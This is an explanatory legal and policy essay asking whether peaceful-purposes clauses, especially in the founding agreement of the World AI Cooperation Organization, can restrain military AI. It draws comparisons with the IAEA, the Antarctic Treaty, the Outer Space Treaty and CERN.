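# Can an international AI body with a "peaceful purposes" clause constrain military AI?

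## What is a peaceful-purposes clause, and what counts as military AI?

A peaceful-purposes clause is treaty wording that ties an organisation, activity or technology to peaceful or civilian use. States began writing such clauses into agreements on nuclear research and energy in the 1950s, and they are now setting up international bodies for artificial intelligence (AI) that keep to civilian work. The main case is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China initiated and which is based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

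The United Nations similarly separates civilian from military AI. In 2025 it agreed to create a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that both mandates cover only non-military uses. Military AI has its own resolutions, beginning with the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), which expressly excludes civilian AI.

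Many states that join these civilian bodies also build or buy AI for their armed forces. Whether a peaceful-purposes clause can restrain these states depends first on whom it binds.

### Why an organisation has only the powers its members give it

An intergovernmental organisation is a body that states create by treaty. A 2011 definition by the International Law Commission, which drafts and codifies international law for the UN, also requires the body to have its own legal personality. This means that it can own property, hire staff and sign agreements in its own name. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reproduces the definition in its glossary. The organisation's founding treaty, or founding agreement, sets out its purposes, powers and organs.

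Unlike a state, which may act on any subject, an international organisation has only the powers that states give it for certain common purposes. The International Court of Justice called this the "principle of speciality" in its *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*. The World Health Organization (WHO) had asked the Court whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, including the WHO's own constitution. The Court declined to answer, by eleven votes to three. It accepted that the WHO could prepare for and deal with the health effects of a nuclear explosion. But the WHO would have to do the same work whether or not the explosion was lawful, so the question of lawfulness lay outside its functions.

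The rule is somewhat flexible, because the Court recognised "implied" powers, which a founding agreement does not mention but the organisation needs to do its job. The Court found no such power here, even though the WHO's stated objective is the highest possible level of health for all peoples. It also relied on the WHO's place in the UN system, where the UN itself, not its specialised agencies, is responsible for the use of force and the regulation of armaments. Two of the dissenting judges thought the majority had misread the question. Judge Shahabuddeen thought the WHO was asking only whether a member would break the WHO's constitution, and he considered that a proper question for it to ask.

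An AI organisation outside the UN system would not face the argument about specialised agencies, but the principle of speciality would still apply. If its members have tasked it only with training engineers and sharing technical standards, it cannot send inspectors to an air force base. A general mission to make AI safe or beneficial is unlikely to imply that power. Members who want inspections have to write them into the founding agreement or add them later.

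### Three kinds of clause

Peaceful-purposes clauses look alike on the page and differ a great deal in whom they bind.

A *scope limit* keeps an organisation out of military matters. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the treaty that established the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, provides that the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". This binds CERN but puts no duty on its members' armed forces. The same article requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available, so weapons laboratories can read them too.

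An *assistance condition* forbids military use of whatever the organisation supplies. The Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) obliges the Agency to ensure, so far as it is able, that nobody uses its assistance "in such a way as to further any military purpose". A state that wants the Agency's help with a project must promise in a project agreement not to use the help this way, and must accept inspections. The condition does not cover what the state does with its own uranium in its own plants. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom already had nuclear weapons when the Statute opened for signature in 1956, and the drafters wanted them as members. The Statute could not take effect until at least three of five states (those three, France and Canada) had ratified it.

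In a *member undertaking*, states promise to limit their own activities, including those the organisation has no part in. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bars members from developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). These duties apply even to a member that has never received help from the organisation that oversees the treaty.

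An invented example shows how much the three differ. An international AI body lends a member state a translation model for its hospitals. The member's army copies the model, trains it further on military vocabulary and uses it to translate intercepted radio messages. The table compares this case with two variations, assuming that the member undertaking is a promise not to use AI for military intelligence.

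| What happens | Scope limit | Assistance condition | Member undertaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The army adapts the borrowed model | No breach | Breach | Breach |
| The body's own staff adapt the model for the army | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| The army builds its own model without the body's help | No breach | No breach | Breach |

When the army adapts the translator, the body has done only civilian work. If the body's founding agreement contains only a scope limit, the army can get its translator this way without anyone breaking the agreement.

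The results in the other two columns depend on drafting. An assistance condition could cover only the model, or it could also cover know-how, which would bar an engineer trained by the body from using those skills on the army's project. The IAEA Statute takes the broader approach, and its safeguards provisions extend to information that the Agency makes available. The result also depends on the meaning of "peaceful" or "military purpose", since states have long disputed whether such words exclude everything an army does or only aggression. An undertaking only to forgo autonomous weapons would still allow a member to use AI to translate radio messages.

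### From payroll to autonomous weapons

The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, notes in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* that AI has no universally agreed definition. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a set of non-binding guidelines that the United States launched in 2023, usefully defines AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence. Military AI, in the broad sense, is any AI developed for or used by armed forces.

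The term "military AI" covers a great deal of office work. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), a US Department of Defense news item, includes systems for payroll, accounting, recruitment and promotion, alongside those that combine intelligence and surveillance data. The term also covers logistics and training, where software plans the delivery of supplies, predicts when a vehicle will need repair or runs a simulated battle. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2023) identified 18 military tasks that take place before anyone selects a target, spread over command and control, information management, logistics and training.

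Closer to the fighting, AI sorts drone footage and intercepted messages and helps commanders compare courses of action. Some systems help select targets. People commonly describe autonomous weapons, at the far end of the range, as weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention once activated. Much of this is already in service or being tested. The United Nations reported in 2025 that some states had tested or fielded uncrewed vehicles that navigate by themselves, swarms, tools for analysing intelligence, and offensive and defensive cyber systems.

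Experts disagree on how much of the range a rule should cover. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Goussac and Boulanin (2026) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), leaves out logistics, health services and human resources, on the grounds that AI in military operations raises concerns under international law that most support functions do not. GC REAIM, an independent commission on responsible military AI, separates operational from administrative uses in much the same way, to help governments decide which applications to deal with first.

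The line is sensible but hard to apply, because the same software could fall on either side. Goussac and Boulanin list predictive maintenance among the AI components of a weapon system, while *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025) places it under logistics.

The meaning of "military" also varies by country. Persi Paoli and colleagues observe that in some countries the armed forces also police the streets, guard borders and bring relief after natural disasters, while other countries restrict them to fighting. So a model that plans flood relief can be civilian in one country and military in another.

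States have not agreed on a definition even for autonomous weapons, which they have discussed for more than a decade. Bruun and colleagues describe two disagreements from 2025. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the description, while most states wanted to drop it, partly because it might create a loophole for weapons that injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the description to cover only systems that perform all three functions (identifying, selecting and engaging a target), while most others thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Bruun and colleagues attribute these disagreements to each state's interest in how much a future agreement would cover.

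A drafter therefore has to choose which military uses of AI the clause covers. A clause that covered the whole range would ban an army's payroll software, and hardly any government would sign or comply with it. A clause that covered only autonomous weapons would still allow the translation of radio messages and most of what armed forces now do with AI.

### Dual-use technology, and the steps from laboratory to battlefield

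Military AI is hard to define partly because AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian disarmament group, warns in its *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* that armed forces can repurpose civilian technology without appropriate testing or safeguards. The translation model in the example does the same thing in the hospital and at the listening post, so whether it counts as military depends on who uses it and for what.

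A rule may also cover one stage in the life of a military AI system and miss the others. *Development* is designing, training and testing the system. *Procurement* is how armed forces acquire it, and *use* is what they then do with it. The General Assembly's 2024 resolution lists eleven stages, from "pre-design" to decommissioning, with development, procurement and use as separate entries.

A clause that forbids states to develop AI for military purposes might not cover the model in the example. The model was originally developed as a hospital tool, which the clause allows, and the army's further training may or may not count as development. If the army had used the model without changing it, the clause would not have applied. A ban on military use has the opposite weakness, because a state could build and test a system and keep it ready without breaching the ban until it switched the system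 on.

In practice the steps overlap. Goussac and Boulanin explain that some armed forces buy finished products while others lead or join long research and design work with the supplier, so procurement includes development. With software and AI, the phases of procurement often overlap and repeat. They add that debate on responsible military AI has so far focused on use, although an army decides much earlier what a supplier must deliver and prove, when it writes its requirements and signs the contract.

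### When a clause constrains anyone

A clause constrains military AI if it makes some state pursue military AI less, later or more openly than it would have without the clause. A state that never planned to build drone swarms is not constrained by a promise to forgo them, even if it keeps the promise. But a state that continues a programme and declares it to the other members because of the clause is constrained, since its rivals can now prepare and its own citizens can object.

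The same test applies to the state that sponsors an organisation, to that state's rivals and to the other members. It is easy to pass in one respect, because only one state has to change course. A clause that delayed one small army's translation project and left the largest military programmes alone would pass, so it also matters which states change course and by how much. Nobody can observe what a state would have done without the clause, so the evidence has to be indirect, such as a cancelled project, a refused request for help or a disclosure the state had no other reason to make.

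States sometimes keep promises that nobody can check or enforce, because of habit, domestic law or concern for their reputation. But when the military advantage is large, a peaceful-purposes clause is likely to constrain them only if it meets four conditions.

1. A duty applies. Someone must owe an obligation that covers the conduct in question. Under a scope limit, the army that adapts a borrowed model owes none.

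2. The definition is usable. An official has to be able to look at a particular system and decide whether the clause covers it. UNIDIR (2026) argues that broad principles for governing AI become testable only when they refer to specific contexts and uses. "Peaceful AI" is much harder to apply than "no AI model may choose a target without human approval".

3. Others can detect a breach. The Biological Weapons Convention has a member undertaking but no formal process for inspection. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in violation of it until, as Wasil and colleagues recount, defectors gave the programme away.

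4. A breach has consequences. If a state misuses IAEA assistance, the Agency's board can demand a remedy, and it must report the breach to all members and to the UN Security Council. If the state still does not comply, the board can cut off assistance and call for the return of equipment, and the Agency can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights. Heavier penalties such as economic sanctions are up to the Security Council.

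## What does the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization commit its members to?

The founding agreement requires little of WAICO's members and, according to public accounts, nothing concerning their armed forces. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, reviewed its main articles and reports that Article 3 expressly restricts WAICO to the civilian domain of AI. This restriction limits the organization's scope, so it binds WAICO and not its members. His account does not include the words "peaceful purposes" or any promise by member states to limit what their armies do.

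Magliveras paraphrases the civilian clause without quoting it, so some questions about its scope depend on wording he does not give. Those questions concern only what WAICO itself may do.

### From proposal to ratification

The Chinese government proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, at the opening of the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Shanghai was already the provisional choice for the headquarters, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025).

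Almost a year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the agreement. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and Xinhua listed the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, among those present. The agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, so it is not a UN agency despite his attendance. *WAICO emerges* (Hárs, 2026) calls it the first international organisation covering AI, which is fair if one excludes older bodies, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), that took up AI alongside other subjects.

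The first 29 signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Pakistan and Indonesia were among the Asian signatories. The United States did not sign. Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July: Dominica, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). This brought the total to 37. By 9 November, the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to 曹 and 孙's Xinhua report *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

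Several governments treated the agreement as a matter for their digital ministries. Russia's minister of digital development, Maksut Shadaev, signed it. His ministry had proposed the signature and cleared it with the foreign and justice ministries and other agencies, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Кабмин одобрил подписание соглашения о создании всемирной организации по ИИ* (2026). Brunei sent its minister for transport and communications, and Togo its minister for digital transformation. Ministries like these usually have no authority over military AI programmes.

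A signature alone does not make a state a member. Under Article 15, the agreement enters into force once three states have ratified it, or formally consented to be bound by it. China was the first to ratify. The standing committee of its legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, in a one-sentence decision that contains no reservation or declaration about military use. Beijing Daily published the decision as *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026).

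Russia followed within two weeks. Its government accepted the agreement in a decree published on 18 November and instructed the foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026). In treaty law, acceptance has the same effect as ratification, so Russia should count as the second of the three required states. No third state appears to have followed by early December 2026, so the agreement is probably not yet in force.

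Until the agreement is binding, the founding members have almost no obligations to WAICO. Under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed a treaty and intends to ratify it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose in the meantime, but building military AI would hardly defeat the purpose of a civilian forum.

### What the civilian limit covers

Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to develop and apply AI in a human-centred way that makes it available to all; to expand cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment; to narrow the "AI divide" between countries by making AI technology and services more accessible; and to deal with the risks of AI while promoting safe, ethical and trustworthy AI.

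The civilian limit stands in Article 3, which turns these purposes into functions. Magliveras lists six:

- running a platform that matches what some members need with what others can supply
- helping members build up their capacity to develop and use AI
- aligning AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and sharing good practice
- strengthening scientific and technical cooperation, including joint work on open-source AI
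- promoting global AI governance, in step with the process at the United Nations
- cooperating with other international organisations.

All six are jobs for the organisation, so a member that builds a drone swarm with its own engineers and money has not interfered with any of them. The limit does bind WAICO's staff. If a defence ministry asked WAICO to train its drone operators, the Secretariat would have to refuse. It also could not use the matching platform to find a supplier of targeting software for an army.

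The exact scope of the limit is less clear, because "civilian domain" could describe the subject of the work or the people who do it. A course in machine translation has a civilian subject even if half the students are army engineers, and Magliveras reports no definition that would settle whether WAICO may admit them. The function of aligning national AI strategies raises a similar problem, because a government's strategy may cover defence as well as health and industry. The Council would presumably have to discuss only the civilian parts.

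Magliveras does not describe an assistance condition either. If WAICO lent a member the hospital translation model from the earlier example, nothing in his account would stop the member's army from adapting it to translate intercepted messages. A project contract or the model's licence could still forbid this, and WAICO could choose to write such terms. How much members could benefit militarily from such sharing is a separate question.

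The agreement refers to peace indirectly, through the Charter of the United Nations, but this reference adds no limit on military AI. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, WAICO is to follow the Charter's purposes, which include maintaining international peace and security. The Charter also forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. However, it already binds every UN member, preserves the right of self-defence, and does not forbid states to develop weapons.

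Chinese state media have presented these light obligations as a reason to join. Three days after the signing, the Xinhua reporters 孙 and 周 (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, described WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation. They wrote that joining would not affect a state's cooperation with third parties or place "unnecessary" restrictions on any country's AI development. They attributed their information to unnamed "relevant parties".

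The word "unnecessary" leaves room for constraints that somebody considers necessary, and the report does not explain who would decide. The word is clearer if read as an assurance to governments that were thinking of joining. That reading also fits the three priorities that 孙 and 周 describe for the organization's work, none of which involves limiting what a member may build. The first is helping developing countries build capacity through policy exchange, technical cooperation, training and joint research. The second is practical cooperation in science and industry, with the matching platform and open-source projects. The third is support for the UN's role in AI governance.

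Magliveras sees more potential in WAICO as a rule-maker. He suggests that it might produce "hard law", meaning binding rules, through principles and guidelines that would need no new treaty, and that these could contribute to the UN's work on AI. This is possible, but he cites no article that lets the Council bind members on matters of substance, and the verbs in Article 3 (match, align, promote, cooperate) suggest coordination. Even if the Council had such a power, it could use it only for civilian AI. The UN discussions that WAICO might influence also exclude military uses, so influencing them would not extend WAICO's reach to military AI.

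### Who decides, and with how many votes

WAICO has two organs, a Secretariat and a Council that makes the decisions. The Council elects a chairperson at its annual plenary session, taking fair geographical spread into account, and can create subsidiary bodies when needed. The agreement does not define the chairperson's powers, and Magliveras expects the Council's rules of procedure to do so.

Under Article 7, the Council can decide only when at least two-thirds of all member states attend. It first seeks consensus, which in most international organisations means that no member formally objects. If the members cannot reach consensus "after every effort has been exhausted", they vote, and a proposal passes if two-thirds of the members present and voting support it.

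Both fractions round up, because a state cannot cast part of a vote. With 38 members, two-thirds is 25.33, so 26 must attend. If exactly 26 attend and all vote, two-thirds is 17.33, so a proposal needs 18 votes. The table shows the same calculation for 29 members and for three, the smallest number with which WAICO could begin work.

| Member states | Must attend | Votes needed if only that many attend and all vote | Votes needed if every member attends and votes |
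|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

If attendance is low, a minority of members can therefore take a decision (18 states out of 38, or 14 out of 29). Magliveras gives 13 for 29 members, which looks like a rounding error, because 13 votes out of 20 is 65 per cent, just short of two-thirds.

The figure of 13 would be right if one of the 20 states abstained. In the UN General Assembly, a state that abstains counts as present but not as voting, and WAICO's Council would probably read the same phrase the same way. One abstention would leave 19 votes, and two-thirds of 19 rounds up to 13. More abstentions would lower that number further. If 26 of 38 members attended and eight abstained, 12 votes would be enough to pass a decision. Because abstaining makes a proposal easier to pass, a state that wants to stop one should vote against it or, if attendance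 is thin, stay away.

Magliveras worries most about the early period, when WAICO might have only three members. Two would then be enough for a meeting, and he writes that a single vote in favour could carry a decision. That is true only if the other state abstains, because if both vote, both must agree. His concern is still reasonable, because if China, Russia and one other state were the first three members, China and Russia could outvote the third on everything. The Council's first decisions are likely to include its rules of procedure, its financial regulations and the scale of contributions, and states that ratified later would inherit them until the Council changed them.

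In a full Council, China's formal power would be modest. Magliveras mentions no veto and no extra votes for the host or for large contributors. If all 38 members voted, blocking a decision would take 13 votes, so China would need 12 allies. Its influence is more likely to come from hosting the organisation and from having more AI technology to share than most other members.

A large majority of members could not use the voting rules to oblige the rest to disclose or limit their military AI, because the agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI. Even if the Council voted 37 to 1 for such a rule, it would be acting outside its functions, much as the World Health Organization was when it asked the International Court of Justice about the legality of nuclear weapons. The majority could still issue a political appeal, though even that might draw the objection that military AI is outside WAICO's remit.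 To impose a duty, the members would have to change the agreement.

### Money, membership and withdrawal

The firmest obligation Magliveras describes is the annual contribution that each member owes under Article 9. The Council sets contributions according to an agreed scale, which follows the one used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. That scale sorts countries into ten contribution classes, with an extra class for the least developed. The Council may also consider a country's level of development and ability to pay. Magliveras finds it unclear why the drafters chose the postal union's model.

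WAICO can also accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals. These contributions need the Council's approval and may not distort or restrict WAICO's purposes and functions. WAICO can also earn "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects", which Magliveras takes to mean that it may sell services to members or others.

This condition could help keep WAICO civilian. If an arms manufacturer offered to pay for a joint project on battlefield drones, the Council would have clear grounds to refuse the money. But the condition does not restrict what donors do elsewhere, so a technology company that supplies an air force could, with the Council's approval, pay for a course in medical AI and keep its military contracts.

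Membership is open to all states, and Article 10 sets no criteria. The Council approves applications. An applicant does not have to renounce any weapon, declare its military AI projects or accept inspections of its laboratories. WAICO's promoters may have had good reason to ask for so little, since low entry requirements help a new organisation grow. 曹 and 孙 reported in November that the Chinese foreign ministry welcomed more members and wanted WAICO to concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. Requiring applicants to disclose military programmes would have made recruitment harder and might have kept out China itself.

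Article 17 lets members leave by giving at least one year's written notice. They must still meet obligations that have already arisen under the agreement, such as unpaid contributions. The exit clause makes little difference to military AI at present, because the organisation does not restrict its members' armies. If members ever added a restriction, a state could escape it by giving a year's notice.

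### No sign of inspections

Magliveras describes no article that would let WAICO inspect a member's facilities or require a report on its AI systems. He also mentions no procedure for settling disputes and no power to suspend a member. He does not say that the agreement lacks these provisions. His account skips several articles, including 4, 8, 11 to 14 and 16, and treaties of this kind often have a clause on disputes or amendments near the end.

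Xinhua's summary of the agreement also makes it likely, though not certain, that WAICO has no power to inspect. 孙 and 周 list purposes, basic principles, functions, structure, decision-making procedures and membership, "and so on", but do not mention inspection or enforcement. A government that had accepted foreign inspectors, or had persuaded others to accept them, would probably have said so, because this would have been the most striking feature of the agreement.

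A clause on disputes or suspension may well exist. It would allow members to argue about the duties in the agreement, such as an unpaid contribution or a Secretariat that had strayed into military work. It would not help a member that wanted to complain about another member's autonomous weapons, because the complaint would have no duty to rest on. (Other organisations have penalties for members that break their promises, but there the members made promises first.)

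The Council can create subsidiary bodies, so it could set up a committee on the safety of civilian AI, and members could volunteer information to it. A subsidiary body normally has no wider powers than the organisation that created it, so this committee could not examine an army's systems either.

### The same exclusion in other AI agreements

European governments and the UN also excluded military uses from their own AI rules, so WAICO's civilian limit is not a sign of special Chinese intentions.

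The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened an AI treaty for signature in September 2024. The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Council of the European Union, 2024) deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities comply with international law, including human rights law.

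Magliveras writes that no state has ratified this convention, but the Dutch government's treaty database records that the European Union ratified it in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe.

The EU's 2024 AI Act does not apply to AI systems that someone supplies or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still covers a translation model that a company sells to both hospitals and armies. If an army adapts a copy of the model and uses it only to read intercepted messages, that use falls outside the Act. The preamble justifies the exclusion partly on the ground that international law is the better framework for AI in armed conflict, and partly on the ground that national security remains the responsibility of each member state.

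The mandates of the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue also leave out military uses. The General Assembly set the terms for both in an August 2025 resolution.

| Instrument | Who has duties under it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO's founding agreement | The organisation; members owe contributions | Everything outside the civilian domain |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | National defence; states may also exempt national security |
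| EU AI Act | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU | AI solely for military, defence or national security purposes |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | The panel, which writes reports | Military uses |

Governments leave defence out of these agreements because they guard their control over it, and many would refuse to sign anything that covered it. Leaving it out lets them make progress on AI in hospitals, schools and courts while they argue about weapons elsewhere. But an agreement can then look comprehensive and still omit the uses of AI that other states fear most.

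The European instruments do no more than WAICO's agreement to make a state pursue military AI less, later or more openly. They differ from it on the civilian side, where the AI Act puts detailed legal duties on companies, backed by fines. The Act's military exclusion exempts armed forces from rules that would otherwise bind them. WAICO's agreement seems to put few duties on anyone's AI, so its limit exempts members' armies from very little.

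The European exclusions are also wider in that they cover national security as well as defence, so an intelligence agency that is not part of the armed forces can fall outside the rules. Under a distinction between civilian and military, such an agency would count as civilian, and WAICO could in principle work with it. Whether the Council would classify it that way depends on the definition, which Magliveras does not report.

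Georgia has signed both the Council of Europe convention and WAICO's agreement. If it ratifies both and both enter into force, the convention will regulate how its public authorities use AI on people in Georgia, and WAICO's agreement will require it to make a yearly contribution to the organization's office in Shanghai. Neither treaty will restrict the Georgian army's development of AI.

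## What has "peaceful" been taken to forbid?

Governments and lawyers read "peaceful" in two ways. The *non-military* reading rules out everything armed forces do, including running a radar or delivering spare parts. The *non-aggressive* reading rules out only unlawful force and threats of it, so armed forces may still prepare for a war of self-defence. Parsonson's *What does “exclusively peaceful” really mean?* quotes the space lawyer Sarah Madden as saying that this broader reading allows military purposes if they are defensive.

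A state that signs a "peaceful purposes" clause gives up almost nothing new if "peaceful" means non-aggressive, because the UN Charter already forbids aggression. If it means non-military, the state gives up military use of whatever the clause covers.

### How treaty law chooses between the readings

Treaties often use "peaceful" without defining it. Lawyers then interpret the word using the rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which also apply to the founding agreements of international organisations. The International Court of Justice used the same approach in 1996 when it decided what the World Health Organization's constitution allowed.

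Under Article 31, an interpreter gives the words their ordinary meaning in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the rest of the text and the preamble. The interpreter must also consider any later agreement between the parties about the meaning, later practice that establishes such an agreement, and other rules of international law that bind them. Article 32 allows the interpreter to use the drafting history to confirm the resulting meaning, or to determine the meaning if Article 31 leaves it unclear or leads to an absurd result.

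The ordinary meaning of "peaceful" does little to settle what the word forbids, since it can describe a country that has an army or a demonstration where nobody carries a rifle. Other rules of international law support reading it as "non-aggressive", because they permit self-defence. The International Institute of Space Law's *Peaceful Purposes* reports that some scholars accept this reading for space. Others reply that the space treaties use the term in a special way, so it must demand more than the general law on force already does.

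That leaves context and practice. Practice counts only if it shows that the parties agree, and silence counts as agreement only when the situation called for a reaction. Even so, the rule favours states with large programmes, because they create practice whenever they launch a military satellite, and a state that thinks the launches unlawful has to keep protesting to stop that practice from settling the meaning.

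### Antarctica: a list of bans and a right to look

Twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed *The Antarctic Treaty* in 1959. Article I reserves the continent for "peaceful purposes only" and prohibits "any measures of a military nature", such as military bases and fortifications, manoeuvres and the testing of any type of weapon. Fortifications are defensive, so the ban on them rules out reading "peaceful" in this treaty to mean only "non-aggressive".

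The second paragraph of Article I of the Antarctic Treaty allows military personnel and equipment to be used for scientific research or any other peaceful purpose. Whether an activity is allowed therefore depends on what is being done, regardless of who does it. An air force crew may fly glaciologists to the South Pole in a military transport plane, but may not practise dropping paratroopers there. The exception was practical, since in the 1950s navies and air forces owned many of the ships and aircraft that could reach Antarctica.

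The treaty also lets states check on each other. The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2020) quotes the rule that all areas, stations, installations and equipment "shall be open at all times to inspection". Under Article VII, states that take part in decisions under the treaty may appoint observers, who can go anywhere on the continent without the host's permission. Each state must also give advance notice of its expeditions and stations, and of any military personnel or equipment it plans to bring. A state that sends soldiers without notice therefore breaches the treaty, even if they are there to do scientific work.

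An observer can easily recognise a gun emplacement, but it is harder to tell whether an antenna has a military use, because the same dish can download satellite images for a glaciologist and for an air force.

No party to the treaty has openly built a military base in Antarctica, but it is hard to say how much the inspections contributed to this. The continent is far from any likely battlefield and very expensive to supply, so most governments already had little reason to fortify it.

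### Space: peaceful on the Moon, military in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty (1967) reuses much of the Antarctic list, but applies it only to the Moon and other celestial bodies. Article IV reserves these "exclusively for peaceful purposes" and prohibits military bases, fortifications, weapons tests and manoeuvres there. As in Antarctica, military personnel may take part in peaceful work. The article also bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction throughout space, including in orbit and on celestial bodies.

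Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, an analysis of the law on solar power satellites, points out that the peaceful-purposes duty in Article IV does not mention "outer space", so it covers the surface of the Moon but not satellite orbits. Some lawyers have tried to extend the duty through Article I, which requires states to use space for the benefit of all countries, and through Articles IX and XI, which refer to peaceful exploration and use. The Institute has some sympathy for this attempt but notes that it would impose duties beyond the terms of Article IV. The preamble does refer to peaceful purposes for space as a whole, but it can only help to interpret the articles and cannot add a duty that the drafters left out.

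States were arguing about the word "peaceful" before the treaty existed. In 1957 the UN General Assembly called for states to send objects through space only for peaceful and scientific purposes. The United States took "peaceful" to mean non-aggressive, while the Soviet Union insisted that it meant non-military and in 1962 proposed a ban on spy satellites. The Soviet Union dropped that demand in 1963, by which time it had its own spy satellites. China and India also appear to have adopted the non-aggressive reading since then.

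Today, military satellites photograph troops, relay orders, detect missile launches and guide bombs. Yet the US Space Force, a military branch, accepts in its June 2020 doctrine that "the use of space is for peaceful purposes", as quoted in an article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy website. *The Legitimacy of the U.S. Space Force Under the Outer Space Treaty* (2021) finds that one reading of the treaty would severely restrain the Space Force, while the other would let it expand by appealing to self-defence. In *The Militarization of Outer Space and the Liability Convention*, Kilibarda (2015) worries that anti-satellite weapons tests are making the term "peaceful" meaningless. He blames the lack of a definition, which lets states find a legal justification for what they do.

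Germany's position shows how governments now combine the two readings. The legal site Verfassungsblog (2026) places Germany among the many states that read "peaceful" as non-aggressive. Yet according to the German statement it quotes, Article IV prohibits using the Moon "for military purposes" but "does not rule out the military use of space per se". This amounts to a non-military rule on the Moon and a non-aggressive one in orbit, which fits the treaty's text rather well.

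The specific ban on weapons of mass destruction has lasted better than the general language about peace. No state is known to have stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit. The Soviet Union came close in the late 1960s with a missile designed to enter orbit and bring its warhead down before completing a full circuit. The United States concluded that this did not breach the treaty. The missile exploited a gap in the ban, but governments could at least argue about a factual question, whether the warhead completed an orbit.

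The rule for the Moon has not faced a real test, because no state has yet had a base there. Article XII opens future stations to visits by other parties, on a reciprocal basis and with advance notice.

### CERN: what a research laboratory could promise

CERN's convention bars the laboratory from "work for military requirements" rather than relying on the word "peaceful". That wording cannot be read as forbidding only aggressive uses, because defensive equipment such as an air-defence radar is also a military requirement.

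Other articles support the clause. Article II confines CERN to a list of activities, such as building particle accelerators, studying cosmic rays and training researchers. Two-thirds of all member states must approve a major new programme. Staff may not take instructions from any government, and the director-general may not accept a gift whose conditions conflict with CERN's purposes. Members can expel a state that fails to meet its obligations by a two-thirds majority. To turn CERN openly to weapons work, a government would have to get the convention amended, which requires written acceptance from every member.

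The duty to publish results probably keeps out even more military work. A defence ministry gains little from research that its rivals can read at the same time. If a ministry offered CERN money for an improved particle detector on condition that the design stay secret, CERN would have to refuse, even if the detector had obvious medical uses.

None of this stopped two of CERN's founding members, Britain and France, from building nuclear weapons, and neither broke the convention by doing so. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952, nine months before the convention opened for signature, and France tested its first in 1960. Article III also lets a member state withhold information if it considers that sharing it would harm its security.

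CERN also could not control how people used its published work. It put the software for the World Wide Web in the public domain in 1993, and armed forces use the web. Physicists trained at CERN can take jobs at weapons laboratories.

The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, Russia, declares that its research results "can be used only for peaceful purposes", according to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025). This wording restricts anyone who uses the results, as well as the institute itself. But JINR can't follow a published paper to every reader, so it has little means of enforcing the restriction. Many German universities and research institutes have adopted "civil clauses", voluntary commitments to work only for civilian and peaceful goals. Like CERN's clause, these bind the institutions' own research, but an institution can drop a clause it adopted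 voluntarily. Since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the European Commission and some governments have begun to question whether such clauses are still useful.

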